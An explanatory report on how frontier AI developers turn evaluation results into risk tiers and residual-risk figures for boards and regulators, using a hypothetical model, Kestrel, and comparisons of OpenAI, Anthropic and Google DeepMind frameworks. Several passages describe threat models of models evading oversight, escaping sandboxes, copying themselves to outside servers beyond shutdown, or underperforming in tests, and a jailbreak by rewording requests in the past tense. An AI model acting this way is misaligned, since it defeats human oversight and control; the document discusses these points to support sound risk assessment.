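# Risk metrics for frontier AI in reports to boards and regulators

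## Who receives frontier AI risk reports and what they must decide

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable AI models, use risk metrics to tell executives, directors and regulators how dangerous those models are and how well the company controls the danger. These metrics range from test scores and incident counts to estimates of lives or money lost. Many help determine a risk tier, a category of risk with responses fixed in advance.

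A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability available at the time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) treats the frontier as shifting with technical progress and with the tools, permissions and operating environment a model has in use, and sets no fixed threshold for model size or computing power. An unchanged model can therefore need a fresh assessment once its developer lets it browse the web or run code on a customer's machines.

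Developers learn about these dangers largely through evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, what it tends to do, and what others can make it do. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) dates the first frameworks to late 2023, when Anthropic and OpenAI each published one and the research organisation METR published a primer on them. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All its members' frameworks cover at least two of three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and autonomous behaviour, such as a model acting against its developers' intentions. Companies handle other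 AI risks under general policies, so a director will learn little about discrimination or privacy from a report that follows only the safety framework.

### What each reader decides

Executives decide whether to train a model, deploy it or pause. If they deploy it, they usually also have to choose who gets access and how. A company can open a model to a few testers, sell access through its own servers, or publish the weights (the learned numbers that make the model work) for anyone to download. It can also use the model internally before any customer sees it. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that outsiders know far less about these internal decisions than about public releases. Evaluations are one factor in release decisions, according to Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.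 Companies also face commercial pressure to release sooner, since they can lose market share if they delay for more testing.

Directors oversee the people who make those decisions. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Frameworks and Standards* that the international risk-management standards ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 make the same distinction. Top management is responsible for managing risk, and an oversight body is responsible for overseeing that management. Directors therefore have to decide whether management's controls work and whether the company should accept the remaining risk. In the frameworks that the memo compared, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive made the final decision on whether certain measures were sufficient, and then had to share their plans with the board. OpenAI gave an oversight role to its board's Safety and Security Committee.

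A body called a "board" can be made up of managers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the framework of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. In it, G42 promises to report evaluation results at least every six months to its executive leadership committee and to a "Frontier AI Governance Board", which consists of the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. The raters counted this as reporting to the board and gave half marks, but judging by the membership, it looks more like managers reporting to other managers.

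Regulators decide whether to investigate a developer, restrict a model or change the rules for everyone, and they have the least information of the three. Developers know what safety problems came up during training and how the model did on internal tests, but much of this never leaves the company. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may produce useless or harmful rules, while waiting for proof may leave the public exposed.

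In older industries the regulator also decides how much risk is acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues note in a 2026 paper that the US Federal Aviation Administration, not the aircraft industry, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Frontier AI developers mostly set their own thresholds. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to give their reasons for going ahead. A regulator can dispute those reasons, but the company still makes the first judgement.

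### Hazard, capability and risk

Suppose a developer has built a model named Kestrel and fears that criminals will use it for ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe such a case, in which a group with moderate resources uses AI to collect email addresses at small firms, generate the malware and write convincing phishing messages.

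In safety engineering, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous event is an event that can cause harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* gives high voltage and pathogens as examples of hazards. Kestrel's skill at breaking into networks is a hazard, and a break-in at a dental practice is a hazardous event. Usage varies, and the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also applies "hazard" to events and activities.

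Capability means the tasks that a model can perform, and how competently, under specific conditions. Capability alone is not risk, because before Kestrel's skill harms anyone, a criminal has to get access to the model, get past its safeguards, pick a victim and beat the victim's defences. Likelihood is the chance that all of these steps happen within a stated period. Severity is how bad the result would be. For the highest level of severity, the Frontier Model Forum points to the UK's National Risk Register, which classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or does tens of billions of pounds of economic damage.

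Risk combines likelihood and severity. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply, but very different risks can have the same product. A thousand ransomware attacks that cost $1 million each and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1 trillion disaster both come to $1 billion in expected losses, yet few boards would treat them alike.

Directors may also know "risk" in another sense. ISO 31000 defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which covers opportunities as well as losses and is based on the organisation's own goals. A late product launch is a risk under this definition, but it may well lower risk in the safety sense, which concerns harm to people. Ziosi and colleagues found in a 2025 memo that safety frameworks tend to leave their definition of risk implicit, so directors have reason to ask which one management has used.

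A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or severity of harm, such as refusal training, monitoring or protection of the model's weights. Residual risk is the risk that remains after accounting for safeguards.

### From a test score to the risk left over

Kestrel's developer gives the model 100 exercises, each of which asks it to break into a simulated company network. Four words that people often use interchangeably have different meanings below.

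| Term | Meaning | In Kestrel's case |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | One observed result under stated conditions | 65 of 100 break-ins completed, in one run with one set of tools |
| Metric | A rule that turns measurements into a comparable figure | The average share completed over five runs, also 65% |
| Indicator | A metric that stands in for something nobody can observe directly | That share, as a sign of how much help a criminal would get |
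| Threshold | A level at which someone has to act | 60%, at which the developer must add safeguards |

An accurate figure can still be a poor indicator. If Kestrel's training included the same exercises, or if it found shortcuts through them, 65 is still an accurate count but exaggerates the help a criminal would get. The figure can also understate that help, because models sometimes perform worse in tests than they do elsewhere.

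Under the developer's safety framework, a model reaches the capability threshold if it lets a moderately skilled group break into a small firm's network without expert help. The framework states this threshold in words, and the developer itself chose a test score of 60% to represent it. Kestrel scored 65%, which puts it in the tier the developer calls High. The Frontier Model Forum calls this kind of threshold an enabling capability threshold. Crossing it does not by itself forbid release, but the developer must then assess whether the model, with its safeguards in place, meets a separate threshold for acceptable deployment. Some developers express that second threshold as a limit on residual risk.

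The developer adds a filter that blocks 97% of harmful requests in testing. Risk managers would call the 65% score a key risk indicator and the 97% block rate a key control indicator. The developer's analysts expect 40 criminal groups to try Kestrel in a year. They think that without safeguards the model would give each group one extra successful attack, at an average cost of $500,000. The risk before safeguards is then 40 × $500,000, or $20 million a year.

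It is tempting to take the 3% of requests that get through and report a residual risk of $600,000. But criminals try again. If one successful request is enough, and each attempt has an independent 3% chance, then a group that makes 20 attempts succeeds with probability

1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.46

and the residual risk is about $9 million, some fifteen times the first answer. If the developer also closes each account after five blocked requests, and the groups cannot open new ones, the probability falls to 14% and the residual risk to about $2.8 million.

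The calculation does not include the 65% score, and only expert judgement connects that score to the assumption of one extra attack per group. Real frameworks have the same gap between scores and risk estimates, usually without showing a calculation. In their 2025 memo, Ziosi and colleagues found that developers seldom map their thresholds to likelihoods or consequences, and that outsiders cannot tell whether a given tier represents as much risk for cyberattacks as for biological weapons. Adding numbers does not solve this, since a single figure can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision. The $9 million estimate is only as good as the guesses behind it, but a director can see those guesses and ask how the estimate would change with 80 groups instead of 40.

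### Why methods from older industries fit badly

A board might want a metric like the one used in aviation, which limits catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single aircraft. Catastrophic failures are those that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. Nuclear engineers can often base their risk estimates on historical rates of component failure.

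Frontier AI has no comparable record. The harms that developers fear most, such as a mass-casualty biological attack carried out with a model's help, have not happened, but that is weak evidence that the risk is low. If frontier models ran for three years without a catastrophe, the usual statistical rule for zero events, which divides three by the length of the record, would give an upper limit of one catastrophe a year at 95% confidence. That would give a board little reassurance, especially since the models would change during those three years. For loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's power to stop them, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) identify the lack of relevant historical data as an obstacle to any estimate. Researchers have more evidence to draw on for cyberattacks. The same paper describes nine cyber risk models in which researchers split an attack into steps, set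 a baseline without AI, and used benchmark results to help estimate what AI changes.

A frontier model is also a poor match for a reactor because it has many uses. It gives medical advice, writes software and operates other programs, and no set of tests covers all these uses. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which researchers tuned models to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable versions. Useful and dangerous skills also often overlap. The biological knowledge that speeds up drug discovery can make a weapon easier to develop, so a developer cannot always remove the hazard as an engineer might replace a toxic coolant.

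Misuse is perhaps the hardest difference to handle. Aviation risk work deals mainly with unintentional failures, whereas AI safety frameworks deal largely with people who intend harm and adapt their methods. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have got past safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense. The block rate can therefore fall below last month's test result as soon as a new trick circulates, even if the model hasn't changed. The calculation for Kestrel has the same weakness because it treats each attempt as independent, while real attackers learn from each refusal.

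The older industries' procedures do carry over to frontier AI. Even without an accident record, a developer can list hazards systematically, set its criteria for acceptable risk before testing, reassess the risk after adding safeguards, and record who accepted the remaining risk.

### What every report has to cover

Executives, directors and regulators all need to know how dangerous the system is, how well the developer controls it, and what has changed since the last report. For Kestrel, the score and the tier help readers judge the danger, while the block rate and the residual risk help them judge the developer's control if they also know how hard the testers tried to get past the filter.

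Readers can easily misread a change in a score. Suppose Kestrel's score rises from 65% to 71% in the next report. If the developer improved the model, the safeguards need another look. If the testers replaced some exercises with easier ones, the rise may mean nothing. If they gave the same model better tools, the 65% was probably too low, and Kestrel was already more dangerous than its developer had reported.

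## What a risk tier measures

Kestrel's developer put the model in the High tier for cyberattacks because of one test score. A director who reads "High" could think it describes Kestrel's capability, the losses to expect, how bad an attack could get, or the protections the company must now run. Developers use the word "level" for all four, sometimes within one document.

### Four things called a level

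A capability level describes what a model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels, High and Critical, by the tasks a model can perform or help someone perform. In cybersecurity, for instance, a model reaches High if it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. The definition does not include how many people would misuse the model.

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) defines a tier as a level of expected harm, which combines likelihood with severity. Anthropic also grades expected harm, and does so in words. Its *Risk Report* (2026) argues that expected harm from known misalignment, meaning model behaviour that departs from what the developers intended, is "low".

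A severity level describes how bad an outcome would be if it happened. OpenAI uses two different minimums. Its *Preparedness Framework* covers "severe harm", meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, covers any single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A cyberattack that caused $5 billion in losses would count under the governance framework but fall far short of the *Preparedness Framework*'s minimum, yet OpenAI describes the dangerous cyber skills in nearly the same words in both. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a still higher threshold, using "catastrophic" for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems.

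A safeguard level, such as one of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs), names a set of protections. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model far below the capability thresholds could run under the ASL-2 standard, and a model that crossed one needed the ASL-3 safeguards. The current policy instead calls for a strong argument that a model is safe, because Anthropic doubts that anyone can yet specify the right tests and protections in advance. "ASL-3 protections" is still the name of a package that includes automatic filters, bug bounties and security controls.

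Kestrel ranks differently on each scale. Its cyber capability is High. Severity is low, because an attack on a small firm costs about $500,000. Expected harm is modest, at about $2.8 million a year with the filter and the account closures. But Kestrel needs demanding safeguards, because the developer's framework bases them on capability rather than expected losses.

Suppose tests show that Kestrel gives a novice little more help with pathogens than a search engine would. Its capability level is low, but the outcome being assessed is an epidemic that could kill a million people. If Kestrel's help added one in a million to the yearly chance of such an epidemic, the expected harm would be one death a year. Nobody can measure a probability that small, so an honest report might rate Kestrel lowest for capability and highest for severity, and leave expected harm blank.

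Expected harm also depends on who can use the model. If the developer withdrew Kestrel from sale and let only twelve vetted employees use it, the expected harm from criminal customers would drop to almost nothing, but the capability level would still be High.

### The grid of domains and levels

Developers usually define capability levels separately for each domain of risk and give a model a level in every domain. The usual domains are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, loss of control, and automated AI research. Automated research is included because a model that speeds up AI development could bring on the other dangers before developers are ready for them.

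The table compares three companies' definitions. OpenAI's entries come from the April 2025 Preparedness Framework, except those for loss of control, which come from the governance framework. Anthropic's come from version 3.4 of its policy, in force since July 2026. Google DeepMind's come from version 3 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in September 2025. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels.

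| Domain | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | High: gives novices meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating known threats. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human intervention | Known weapons: significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. Novel weapons: stands in for scarce world-leading specialists on a well-resourced team | Gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm at severe scale |
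| Cyberattack | High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale operations, for example by automating attacks on reasonably hardened targets. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devises and executes new attack strategies from a high-level goal | No threshold | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale |
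| Loss of control | Tier 2: matches an expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection. Tier 3: outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably rule out that it is evading control | People rely on it heavily, it has wide access to sensitive assets, and it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much likelier | Level 1: evades basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out serious damage to human control. Level 2: the same is true even when Google monitors the model's reasoning |
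| Automated AI research | High: equals giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or plausibly accounts for a doubling in the pace of AI progress | Acceleration: has sped up AI progress substantially against historical rates. Automation: does the work of any AI research team at Google at comparable cost |

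These definitions will keep changing. Anthropic (2026) rewrote its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026, and OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to revise its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI was still using High and Critical in November 2026, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

The same model can fall into different tiers under definitions that look alike. OpenAI's High level for biology covers help with creating a known weapon, while Anthropic's threshold also includes help with deploying it. A model that could guide a novice through growing a pathogen, but not through releasing it, would be High at OpenAI and might stay below Anthropic's threshold.

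OpenAI and Anthropic set different numerical thresholds for automated research. One way to reach OpenAI's Critical level is a fivefold speed-up that lasts several months. Anthropic's threshold is a doubled rate of progress, provided that automation plausibly explains much of it. A company whose research had sped up threefold could be past Anthropic's threshold but short of OpenAI's. Because progress compounds, doubling the rate squares the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, a normal year's ninefold gain in effective computing power would become an 81-fold gain.

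Anthropic's loss-of-control threshold depends on how a model is used as well as what it can do. An unchanged model can cross the threshold once the company relies on the model more and gives it access to more systems. Anthropic has no cyber threshold, so Kestrel's cyber cell would be empty, which would not mean that its cyber risk is low.

Google DeepMind's definition of its cyber level combines capability with harm: a model must be able to help with attacks, and that help must add expected harm at severe scale. A test of the model's ability to break into systems cannot show by itself whether the model meets this definition, because expected harm also depends on how many attackers there are and what they could do without the model.

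A high level in one row of the grid can undermine the evidence in the others. OpenAI warns that a model that has High cyber skills and can act for long periods without direction might get past the company's sandboxes (closed environments for running models) and monitoring. OpenAI could then lose the ability to track and reduce all the other risks.

A risk tier is supposed to determine the company's response, and here too the companies differ. At High, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before external release for biology and cyber, but only security controls for automated research. At Critical, it halts further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. For each threshold, Anthropic lists the measures it plans to take itself and those it recommends for the whole industry but does not promise to take alone. For novel weapons, it plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3.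 Its recommendation to the industry would probably mean security at about the fourth of five grades proposed by RAND, a research organisation. A director who hears that an Anthropic threshold "calls for" a safeguard should ask whether the company plans to adopt it or only recommends it for the industry.

### What the EU Code requires

Risk tiers were already a company practice, and the EU's code of practice makes them a commitment for developers that sign it. Under the final text of July 2025, signatories must define tiers for each systemic risk, the EU's term for large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models. They must define the tiers in terms of capabilities and may also use the model's tendencies, risk estimates or other metrics. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. Developers can use other criteria where tiers do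 not suit a risk, except for the four risks the code singles out: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

OpenAI's governance framework also serves as its public summary under the Code. It has three tiers each for weapons, cyber offence and loss of control. The upper two tiers for weapons and cyber offence largely repeat the High and Critical wording. OpenAI lists no tiers for manipulation and calls its approach "exploratory".

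The demand for an unreached tier may require a developer to add one. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) places the company's model Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity. The governance framework's top cyber tier has almost the same definition, so Astra would reach that tier too. OpenAI would then need to add a fourth tier to have one that Astra has not reached.

### Two thresholds in sequence

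The thresholds in the grid are what the Frontier Model Forum calls enabling capability thresholds. Meta's example is "PhD level proficiency in biology", where it could help someone build a weapon. A model that crosses one of these thresholds must still meet the threshold for acceptable training or deployment. That judgement depends on the capability results, how well the safeguards are expected to work and how well society could absorb an attack.

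Kestrel has already crossed its capability threshold. Suppose its developer accepts up to $5 million a year in expected losses. With the filter alone, the residual risk is about $9 million and Kestrel fails. Adding account closures cuts the risk to about $2.8 million and Kestrel passes, although its capability has not changed. By checking capability first, developers avoid building heavy safeguards for models that don't need them and learn when to start work on safeguards for models that do.

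A developer may have to decide more than once whether a model's risk is acceptable. At OpenAI, a model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it goes to outside users. At each stage OpenAI judges the combined protections against the model's capabilities and its access, so the same model can be acceptable in a sealed research cluster but not on a customer's laptop.

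Some companies use the same words for different thresholds. In the Forum's 2025 description, Meta uses "Moderate", "High" and "Critical" to grade the risk of a planned release, which may be closed, limited or open-weight. OpenAI uses "High" and "Critical" to grade a model's capability before any decision about release. The same model could therefore be High at OpenAI and Moderate at Meta even if the two companies agreed about what it can do.

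The threshold for acceptable deployment is usually the vaguer of the two. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Amazon requires them to "appropriately mitigate" it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores each of the twelve developers below 25% on defining how much risk they will accept, and criticises thresholds that use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

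Both thresholds also need a baseline. OpenAI compares a model's help with biological weapons to the tools available in 2021, so the baseline stays fixed as other AI models improve. The alternative is to measure the extra risk that a model adds to what is already available. The Forum notes that a fixed baseline may hold back a careful developer while less careful ones carry on. Measuring only the extra risk can let the total build up, which the Forum calls "risk creep". If each new model is allowed to raise the existing risk by 5%, fourteen releases could roughly double it without any developer breaking its rule.

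### The Oxford proposal

Caputo and colleagues wrote their memo after the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative brought together experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. They want tiers to follow expected harm as closely as the evidence allows. They recommend quantitative tiers where developers can model the risk, scenario-based tiers where they cannot, and capability-based tiers only where neither approach works.

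A quantitative tier specifies an X% chance of Y harm. In the memo's illustration, a company might accept an 85% chance of fairly insignificant harm but refuse a 95% chance, and accept a 1% chance of serious harm but refuse a 5% chance. One reason to prefer such tiers is that they measure how much risk a system poses, whereas a capability result shows only that a dangerous ability exists. They also show whether a safeguard lowers the likelihood of harm or its severity. A company with a fixed risk budget can then use them to find the cheapest set of safeguards that brings the model down to an acceptable tier.

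Caputo and colleagues think cybersecurity suits this approach best. Its long record can serve as a baseline, and existing reporting systems will pick up many attacks. They also expect minor harms to come before major ones, since attackers will exploit weak systems before hardened ones. Analysts can use those minor harms to correct their models, whereas biology offers far fewer small events to learn from.

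Scenario-based tiers are for risks whose estimates are too uncertain, or whose harm can't be quantified, such as damage to fundamental rights. Developers choose a few representative scenarios. The top tier means that a scenario has fully come true, and the lower tiers mean that it has partly come true. For loss of control, a low tier might be a model that looks for passwords it doesn't need. A middle tier might be a copy of the model that runs on an outside server until staff shut it down, and the top tier might be a copy that nobody can shut down. Taken literally, the scheme would put a model in the top tier only when it was too late to prevent the harm, so the lower tiers have to serve as warnings.

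Capability-based tiers rank last, even though they are the easiest to apply. A standard set of tests can miss a model with uneven skills, and a pass doesn't show how much harm would follow if the safeguards failed. Test results also show only the minimum a model can do, and OpenAI treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound.

Developers and the EU Code both start from capability, which the Oxford group ranks last. There is a decent case for starting there, because outsiders can repeat a capability test, while an estimate of expected harm needs facts about criminals and terrorists that AI companies seldom have. The memo concedes that governments are better placed to collect those facts. The Oxford group's ranking looks workable for cyberattacks now. For biology and loss of control, developers will probably depend on capability tiers for some time, and describing what the model can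 do is better than making up a probability.

A model's expected-harm tier can also change over time even if the model doesn't. If the number of criminal groups that try Kestrel doubles from 40 to 80, its residual risk rises to about $5.6 million, which exceeds the $5 million limit. Caputo and colleagues therefore want developers to reclassify models after release when attackers or their methods change. They also want a safety buffer below each limit, wider where measurement is poor and wider at higher tiers.

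### Why levels cannot be averaged

Risk levels form an ordinal scale, which means they give an order but not the distance between levels. Critical is worse than High, but the definitions don't set how much worse. Boards like a single number, and people may be tempted to derive one from a grid of levels, but the levels are only ranks.

Suppose Kestrel's developer has two more models. Heron is specialized for security work, and Merlin is a larger general model. An analyst scores "below High" as 1, High as 2 and Critical as 3.

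| Domain | Kestrel | Heron | Merlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Cyberattack | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Loss of control | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Automated AI research | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Maximum | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Kestrel and Heron have the same average. Under OpenAI's rules, though, Kestrel would need safeguards before release, while the company would have to halt further development of Heron until it had specified safeguards fit for a Critical model. A board shown only the average would not see the one rating that needs its immediate attention.

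The average also depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers. The analyst could just as well have scored the levels 1, 2 and 10, which keeps them in the same order. Heron's average would then be 3.25 and Kestrel's 1.5. With scores of 1, 5 and 6, Heron's would be 2.25 and Kestrel's 3, making Kestrel the worse of the two. The ranking reverses even though neither model has changed, so the average does not measure anything about them.

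The maximum stays the same under any such renumbering, and it does reflect Heron's cyber level. But a report that gave only the maximum would show no change if Heron were replaced by Merlin, which has the same cyber level and has also reached High in biology and automated research. Using the maximum also assumes that Critical in one domain always outranks High in another, and the labels don't establish that.

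A board is better off seeing each model's level in every domain, with every changed level marked. With four domains, this takes four lines.

### The trouble with risk matrices

Caputo and colleagues illustrate their quantitative tiers with a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity in which each cell's colour gives the tier. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases under 10%. Very different risks can fall in the same cell, and a smaller risk can get a higher rating than a larger one.

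One of his examples uses a matrix with four cells. Likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1, with a cut at 0.5. A hazard is Low if both figures are below the cut, Medium if one is above it, and High if both are. Suppose the two figures always add up to 0.75, so that more likely hazards are less severe. A hazard with likelihood 0.4 and severity 0.35 is rated Low, and its expected harm is 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14. A hazard with likelihood 0.7 and severity 0.05 is rated Medium, but its expected harm is only 0.035, a quarter as much. Every Low hazard in this set has an expected harm above 0.125 and every Medium one is below that, so a manager who used the ratings to decide which hazards to address first would do worse than one who chose at random.

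Risk matrices are least reliable when likelihood falls as severity rises, and frontier AI risks largely follow this pattern. Petty fraud with a model's help is common but does little harm per incident, while a mass-casualty attack would be rare but far more severe.

Cox set out conditions that a colouring should meet and advised managers to use matrices with caution and to explain the judgements inside them. E. S. Levine's *Improving Risk Matrices* (2012) proposed logarithmic axes, on which each step multiplies likelihood or severity by a constant, often ten. Hazards with equal expected harm then lie along straight diagonals, which the colours can follow much more closely. Nijs Jan Duijm's *Recommendations on the Use and Design of Risk Matrices* (2015) discussed colourings that reflect an aversion to major disasters. Rating a rare catastrophe above a frequent nuisance with the same expected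 loss is a legitimate policy choice for a company. Duijm also suggested replacing the matrix in some cases with a diagram that has continuous scales and no cells.

These repairs help only if the axes have numbers. Even then, a cell that covers a yearly chance of 0.1% to 1% and a loss of $1 billion to $10 billion includes expected losses from $1 million to $100 million a year. For a cyber risk with a decent model, the developer can print the estimate and its range next to the coloured cell. If management can't supply a range, a director should treat the colour as an opinion and ask who assigned it.

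## How evaluation results place a model in a tier

A developer assigns a tier after a series of inferences. It describes a way the model could cause severe harm, identifies the abilities this would require, and sets tasks that test them. It then gets the model to perform as well as it can, scores the results, compares the scores with a cut-off, and has experts interpret them. Each step depends on an assumption, and a wrong assumption can put a model in the wrong tier even if every test ran perfectly.

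### From a threat scenario to a tier

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one such chain in enough detail to follow. Astra is OpenAI's flagship model, released in September 2026. The chain ends with Astra's placement at the High level for biological and chemical weapons.

In the threat scenario, a novice tries to make a known pathogen by repeatedly asking a model for help. OpenAI developed three detailed versions, each with a different pathogen and attacker, and assumes that they represent the other routes to a weapon well enough. OpenAI showed the scenarios only to selected third parties because publishing them might help attackers, so most outsiders can't check this assumption.

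OpenAI works out the relevant abilities from the scenario. It hypothesises that one of the main things holding novices back is a lack of laboratory skill, especially tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing experiments rather than by reading. If novices mostly fail for another reason, such as trouble getting materials, a model could do well on every test without adding much risk.

The tasks are four sets of written questions, mostly about experiments that have gone wrong. The assumption is that a model that can find the fault in a written question could also help a beginner in the lab.

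Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out a model's full ability. OpenAI tried various prompts and supporting software for Astra. Setting a tier from the results assumes that a determined user wouldn't get much more out of Astra than the testers did, but OpenAI warns that longer runs or further training might bring out more.

Evaluators need a rule for combining repeated attempts into a score. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, found that the model solved 9 of 10 long attack exercises at least once but had an average success rate of 59%. The first figure is more relevant when an attacker can retry easily, and the second when the attacker gets only one chance, so choosing between them requires an assumption about the attacker.

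OpenAI set the cut-off for three of its four biology tests at about the 80th percentile of human experts. For the fourth, it used the score that experts would get as a group if their most common answer to each question counted as the group's answer.

| Test | Questions | Cut-off | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, some with images | 322 | 31% (36 virologists) | 55.8% | 63.1% |
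| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 108 | 54% (19 scientists) | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% (experts' consensus) | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 156 | 36.4% (12 scientists) | 48.4% | 63.5% |

These cut-offs rest on the assumption that a model gives a novice meaningful help once it troubleshoots as well as a strong expert, but a novice might benefit from much weaker advice. The panels are also small. In a panel of 12, only two or three people score above the 80th percentile, so a different 12 scientists could have produced a noticeably different cut-off.

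Expert judgement is used when the results disagree. With refusals counted as correct, three of the four tests are above their cut-offs. Two of those three may be saturated, meaning models now score too high for the test to separate them, and OpenAI is considering retiring both. OpenAI decided to treat Astra as High as a precaution, and added that studies in real laboratories might change that conclusion.

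The tier then determines the safeguards. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs, and the company's leadership decides whether they are sufficient. Assigning safeguards by tier means assuming that models in the same tier need similar protection, even if one barely qualifies for that tier and another nearly qualifies for the next.

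### A laboratory trial with novices

Hong and colleagues tested the assumption about written questions in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). They randomly assigned 153 novices to two groups, one that could use AI models from mid-2025 and one that had only the internet. In summer 2025, the participants attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from genetic material. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the investigators did not know who was in which group.

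In the AI group, 5.2% (about four people) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% (about five people) in the internet group. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI help multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

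This null result does not rule out a substantial benefit from AI. A rough 95% interval for the difference in completion runs from 10 percentage points lower with AI to 7 points higher, and a 7-point gain would about double the internet group's rate. Because so few people finished in either group, a trial of this size had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if AI raised completion to about 22%.

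The trial supports the narrower conclusion that mid-2025 models did not make most novices competent at this work within a summer. It is also good evidence that a model's score on written questions does not measure how much it helps a beginner. A developer cannot use the trial to clear a 2026 model, because later models may give better advice and people may have become better at asking for it. Each new generation therefore needs its own trial, but such trials take months, which is often longer than the time between models.

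### Ruling a capability out and showing that it is present

One confirmed success can show that a model has an ability. Failures are weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, because another attempt or a better tester might succeed.

Suppose Kestrel, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, fails 20 attempts out of 20 to break into a hardened server. If its true success rate is p, the chance of 20 straight failures is (1 − p)²⁰. The usual upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

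p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

The result is compatible with a true success rate as high as about 14%, using a one-sided 95% bound. At that rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. To lower the bound to 1%, the developer would need 299 attempts without a success, and each attempt at a long exercise can take a model many hours.

Small samples also make comparisons unreliable. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported that a simulated network attack was completed in 3 of 10 attempts in one set and 6 of 10 in another. These results are not enough to establish that ability doubled. The 95% interval for the completion rate runs from about 7% to 65% for the first set and from about 26% to 88% for the second. Intervals can overlap even when the true rates differ, so a direct test is better.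 If the true rates were the same, a gap at least this wide would appear about 37% of the time. Reliably telling a true rate of 30% from one of 60% would take about 42 attempts in each set.

The difference between 3 and 6 completions may not affect a model's tier. If the capability threshold concerns what a model can do at all, 3 completions of the whole attack are enough to meet it. The difference matters more for an estimate of expected losses.

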